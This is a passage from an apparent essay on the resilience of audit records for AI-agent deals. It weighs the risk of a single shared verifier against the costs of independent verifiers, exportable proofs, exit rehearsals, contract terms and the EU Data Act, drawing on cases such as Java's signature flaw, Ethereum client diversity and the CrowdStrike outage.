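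| Payment | The card networks, which each decide which agents to approve | Evidence that an agent had approval on the day of the deal |
| Attestation | Chip makers, mainly Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which certify the keys in their own chips; cloud companies often check the reports | Certificates and approved hashes for old chips and firmware |

Companies can switch identity providers, at some cost, but some parts of an agent's identity don't move with them. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai calls portable identity across vendors one of the biggest unsolved problems. AGNTCY, a set of components for finding, identifying and monitoring agents, is another possible basis for portable identity. Cisco and its partners donated it to the Linux Foundation in July 2025.

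Attestation is the hardest part to replace because only a chip's maker can vouch for the key inside it. Adding a second cloud provider doesn't remove this dependence on the maker if both providers use the same chips.

The audit architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz allows different parties to run the attestation service, the record store and the transparency log, depending on what the auditor requires. Separate operators would limit the damage if one of them failed or cheated. But the draft doesn't require them, and a vendor could sell all three components together, which would probably be cheaper and easier to install.

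### When everyone uses the same verifier

Lock-in costs a company money, and a shared fault can leave errors in its records undetected. If the buyer, the supplier and the auditor all run the same verifier, a single bug can make all three accept the same false record. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation but would provide no more evidence than a single check.

Verifiers have had bugs as bad as this. *Psychic Signatures in Java* (Madden, 2022) describes a flaw in Java versions 15 to 18. A widely used type of signature consists of two numbers, and a verifier must reject the signature if either is zero. Java's new code omitted that check, so a signature made of two zeros passed for any message and any public key. Anyone could have forged an acceptance for $14,000 in the buyer's name and an affected verifier would have passed it, but a verifier that used an unaffected library would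 have rejected it.

A second verifier helps most if it fails on different records from the first. If each of two verifiers wrongly accepts one forgery in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one forgery in a million. This result depends mainly on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Working independently, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

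The programmers had never spoken to one another, and each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases more than one program failed, about ten times as many as unrelated mistakes would have produced. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. These shared failures happened because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

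The counts show that a second implementation is useful, although the result is sometimes taken as proof of the opposite. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. That is far more than the expected figure of less than one, but about 50 times fewer than for a single program.

The experiment used students, one programming language and a geometry problem, so its exact figures won't carry over to audit software, but its general finding probably applies because developers still misread the same ambiguous sentences. Shared failures are also harder to detect by comparing two verifiers than by comparing the students' programs. A verifier can only accept or reject, so two that fail on the same record always give the same wrong answer, whereas programs with more complicated outputs can fail in visibly different ways.

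The comparison of MCP's Python and TypeScript SDKs in *MCPGuard* supports the same conclusion. When one SDK failed to enforce a content rule, the other usually did enforce it, so an auditor who ran both on suitable test messages would have noticed the difference. For five rules, both SDKs accepted messages they should have rejected. Developers who use the same language model to write their code may share even more mistakes, although neither study tested this.

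#### Ethereum's two thresholds

The people who run Ethereum, a large blockchain, have thought about this problem more than most. Operators deposit currency and vote on each new block of transactions, and their votes are weighted by deposit size. They can choose which of several independently written programs, called clients, to run. A block becomes final, meaning the network will not normally reverse it, once operators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it.

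If a client used for more than one-third of the deposits stops working, the rest cannot reach the two-thirds needed to make new blocks final until somebody fixes it. If a client used for more than two-thirds has a bug that makes it accept an invalid block, its users can make that block final without anyone else's vote. They can't easily return to the valid chain, because the network fines operators who vote for conflicting histories.

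A failure in December 2025 tested the lower threshold. Shortly after an upgrade, a bug in the Prysm client overloaded the computers that ran it. According to Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, the share of operators voting fell to about 75% and the network missed 248 blocks over 42 voting periods, or a little over four hours. Blocks still became final because enough operators used other clients. Roughly half of the network then used Lighthouse, the most popular client, and the same bug in Lighthouse would have stopped blocks from becoming final.

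Using several clients does not guarantee safety. In February 2025, three Ethereum clients written by separate teams, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the same wrong address in their settings for the Holesky test network. Most operators there voted for an invalid block, and it took about two weeks before blocks became final again.

The difference between a bug that stops the work and one that makes a false record official also applies to audits. The thresholds don't, because a buyer, a supplier and an auditor don't settle a dispute by voting. Ethereum's clients all check every block within seconds, so a disagreement shows up at once, but an audit record may wait years before anyone checks it with different software.

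#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

In its own analysis, CrowdStrike traced the crash to an update that relied on 21 input values when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have touched. CrowdStrike's developers had built their update-checking program on the same assumption of 21 values, so the faulty update passed. Months of normal operation had not exposed the mistake because earlier updates had never used the last value.

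Microsoft estimated that the July 2024 CrowdStrike crash affected less than 1% of Windows computers, but many of these belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Similarly, a verifier's share of large or disputed deals would be a better measure of the risk it poses than its share of all installations.

The comparison has limits. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine, but a verifier does not need to run there. The crash was also obvious, whereas a verifier that wrongly accepts records would keep running normally, so its bug could do less damage each day but last much longer. The closest parallel is the checking program, which missed the mistake because it contained the same one.

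Vendors often send an update to every customer on the same day. If the auditor waits a month before installing a new verifier and checks some records with both versions, a new bug may show up as a disagreement between their results. This wouldn't help with a bug that was there from the start.

### The case for one implementation

The most obvious advantage of a dominant implementation is less fragmentation. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that before A2A, engineers had to write separate code for every pair of agent systems that needed to work together. IBM merged its own competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. In the TechTarget article, Gary Lerhaupt of Salesforce welcomes how quickly vendors settled on MCP and A2A instead of creating "15 variants".

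These are arguments for a common protocol, which companies can adopt without all running the same software. Running the same software does have a further benefit, because two copies of the same verifier won't disagree about whether a record without a currency is valid, so a dishonest buyer can't exploit the difference. However, nobody notices when both copies depart from the specification in the same way.

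Pooled maintenance is a stronger argument for a dominant implementation. One well-funded team can fix a flaw once for everybody, as Java's maintainers did with the blank signatures, while six small teams might leave some users exposed for months. Official SDKs also keep up with new versions of the protocol. Four of MCP's SDKs supported the July 2026 revision before its release, though the Ruby SDK reached the top tier only around October.

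Even heavily used software can be poorly maintained. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. When researchers disclosed its Heartbleed bug in April 2014, about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. The project had one full-time developer and received around $2,000 a year in donations. Each company that used OpenSSL could reasonably have assumed that someone else was paying for its upkeep. Large technology companies funded the project only after the bug became public.

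Audits would also be simpler, because an auditor could learn one product well, and two auditors using the same tool would seldom disagree about whether a signature was valid. But their agreement would be weaker evidence because, as with three copies of one verifier, the same fault could affect both results.

On balance, it seems reasonable for two trading companies to use the same software to write their records, but the auditor should use different software to check them. This costs less than it might seem, because a verifier is much smaller than a full audit product. It checks signatures, log proofs and required fields, and needs no connection to either company's agents.

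### What companies can do, and what it costs

The cheapest remedy is to export records together with their proofs. For each deal, the supplier should keep the original signed bytes, the log receipts, the public keys in force that day, evidence that the credentials were still valid, and any random secrets needed to open hashed fields. At 10,000 deals a year and 100 kilobytes per deal, this takes one gigabyte a year. The export format can be a problem, since a vendor could offer only a spreadsheet of dates and prices, which is easy to read but contains no proof. Even a full export is useless if only the vendor's verifier can check it. The supplier also has to make the export before the vendor closes or a dispute begins.

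Companies can also **collect log receipts from different operators**, so that the evidence survives if one log fails. Chrome and Safari already require website certificates to come with promises to record them from at least two operators' logs. The rule proved useful in May 2020, when attackers broke into a server for one of DigiCert's certificate logs and may have exposed its signing key. DigiCert retired the log, and websites whose certificates also had promises from other logs continued to work. Every extra receipt adds a registration fee and another operator that learns when the supplier does business. Two operators may also run the same log software or rent servers from the same cloud company, so a single fault could affect both.

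**A second verifier** is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at shared faults. If a bug affects a fraction *f* of records, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one affected record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a bug affects one record in 100, a random sample of 100 records has a 63% chance of including an affected record. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is under 10%, and reaching 95% would take a sample of about 3,000. A fraudster who knew of a rare bug would use it sparingly, so random sampling should catch widespread mistakes better than deliberate fraud.

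The auditor should therefore run the second verifier on every disputed or unusually large deal, and on a random sample of the rest. A company that runs the second verifier in-house may as well check every record, since 10,000 records at ten milliseconds each take under two minutes. Sampling makes more sense when an outside firm charges for each check. The main expense is likely to be the staff who investigate disagreements, most of which will probably be harmless. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the second verifier will still miss some of the same errors as the first.

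A **rehearsed exit** tests whether the other arrangements work. Once a year, the supplier could export three months of records, disconnect from the vendor, and ask an outside auditor to verify the records on a computer with none of the vendor's software. This might take a few days of staff time and would reveal missing keys while the vendor could still supply them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to test their exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. But a rehearsal with a helpful vendor is easier than a real exit from a bankrupt one, and it can't show how many counterparties would leave.

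Most of this is easier to obtain through **procurement terms**, if the company asks before it signs. Farrell and Klemperer's account of early competition suggests why, since vendors offer their best terms to customers they have yet to win. A contract could require

- exports in the published format, with signatures and log receipts intact,
- a permanent right to run the verifier on old records,
- deposit of the vendor's source code with a third party, who releases it if the vendor closes, and
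- a written list of every known difference between the product and the specification.

A large buyer can demand these terms, but a supplier with 170 counterparties on one platform has little bargaining power. No single contract will cover the cost of a second implementation, but an industry group or a marketplace could fund a small independent verifier for all its members, at much less cost to each than funding one alone.

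The EU's Data Act gives some of these rights to customers with little bargaining power. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied since 12 September 2025, and would normally cover an audit platform sold as an online service. The provider can't require more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days and give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching, although it may charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

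The Act suits ordinary business data better than evidence. Providers of online software must export metadata, as well as what the customer entered, in a common machine-readable format. The supplier could argue that this includes signatures and log receipts. The provider might answer that some of them reveal how its service works and are therefore trade secrets, which the Act lets it withhold. The contract must list the exportable data, so the supplier can avoid this dispute by having the signatures and receipts named there.

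In the earlier example, the Data Act might reduce the supplier's migration bill and, if the proofs are included, protect its history. But the Act does not oblige the 34 counterparties to accept records from platform B, and their refusal would still cost the supplier $306,000.
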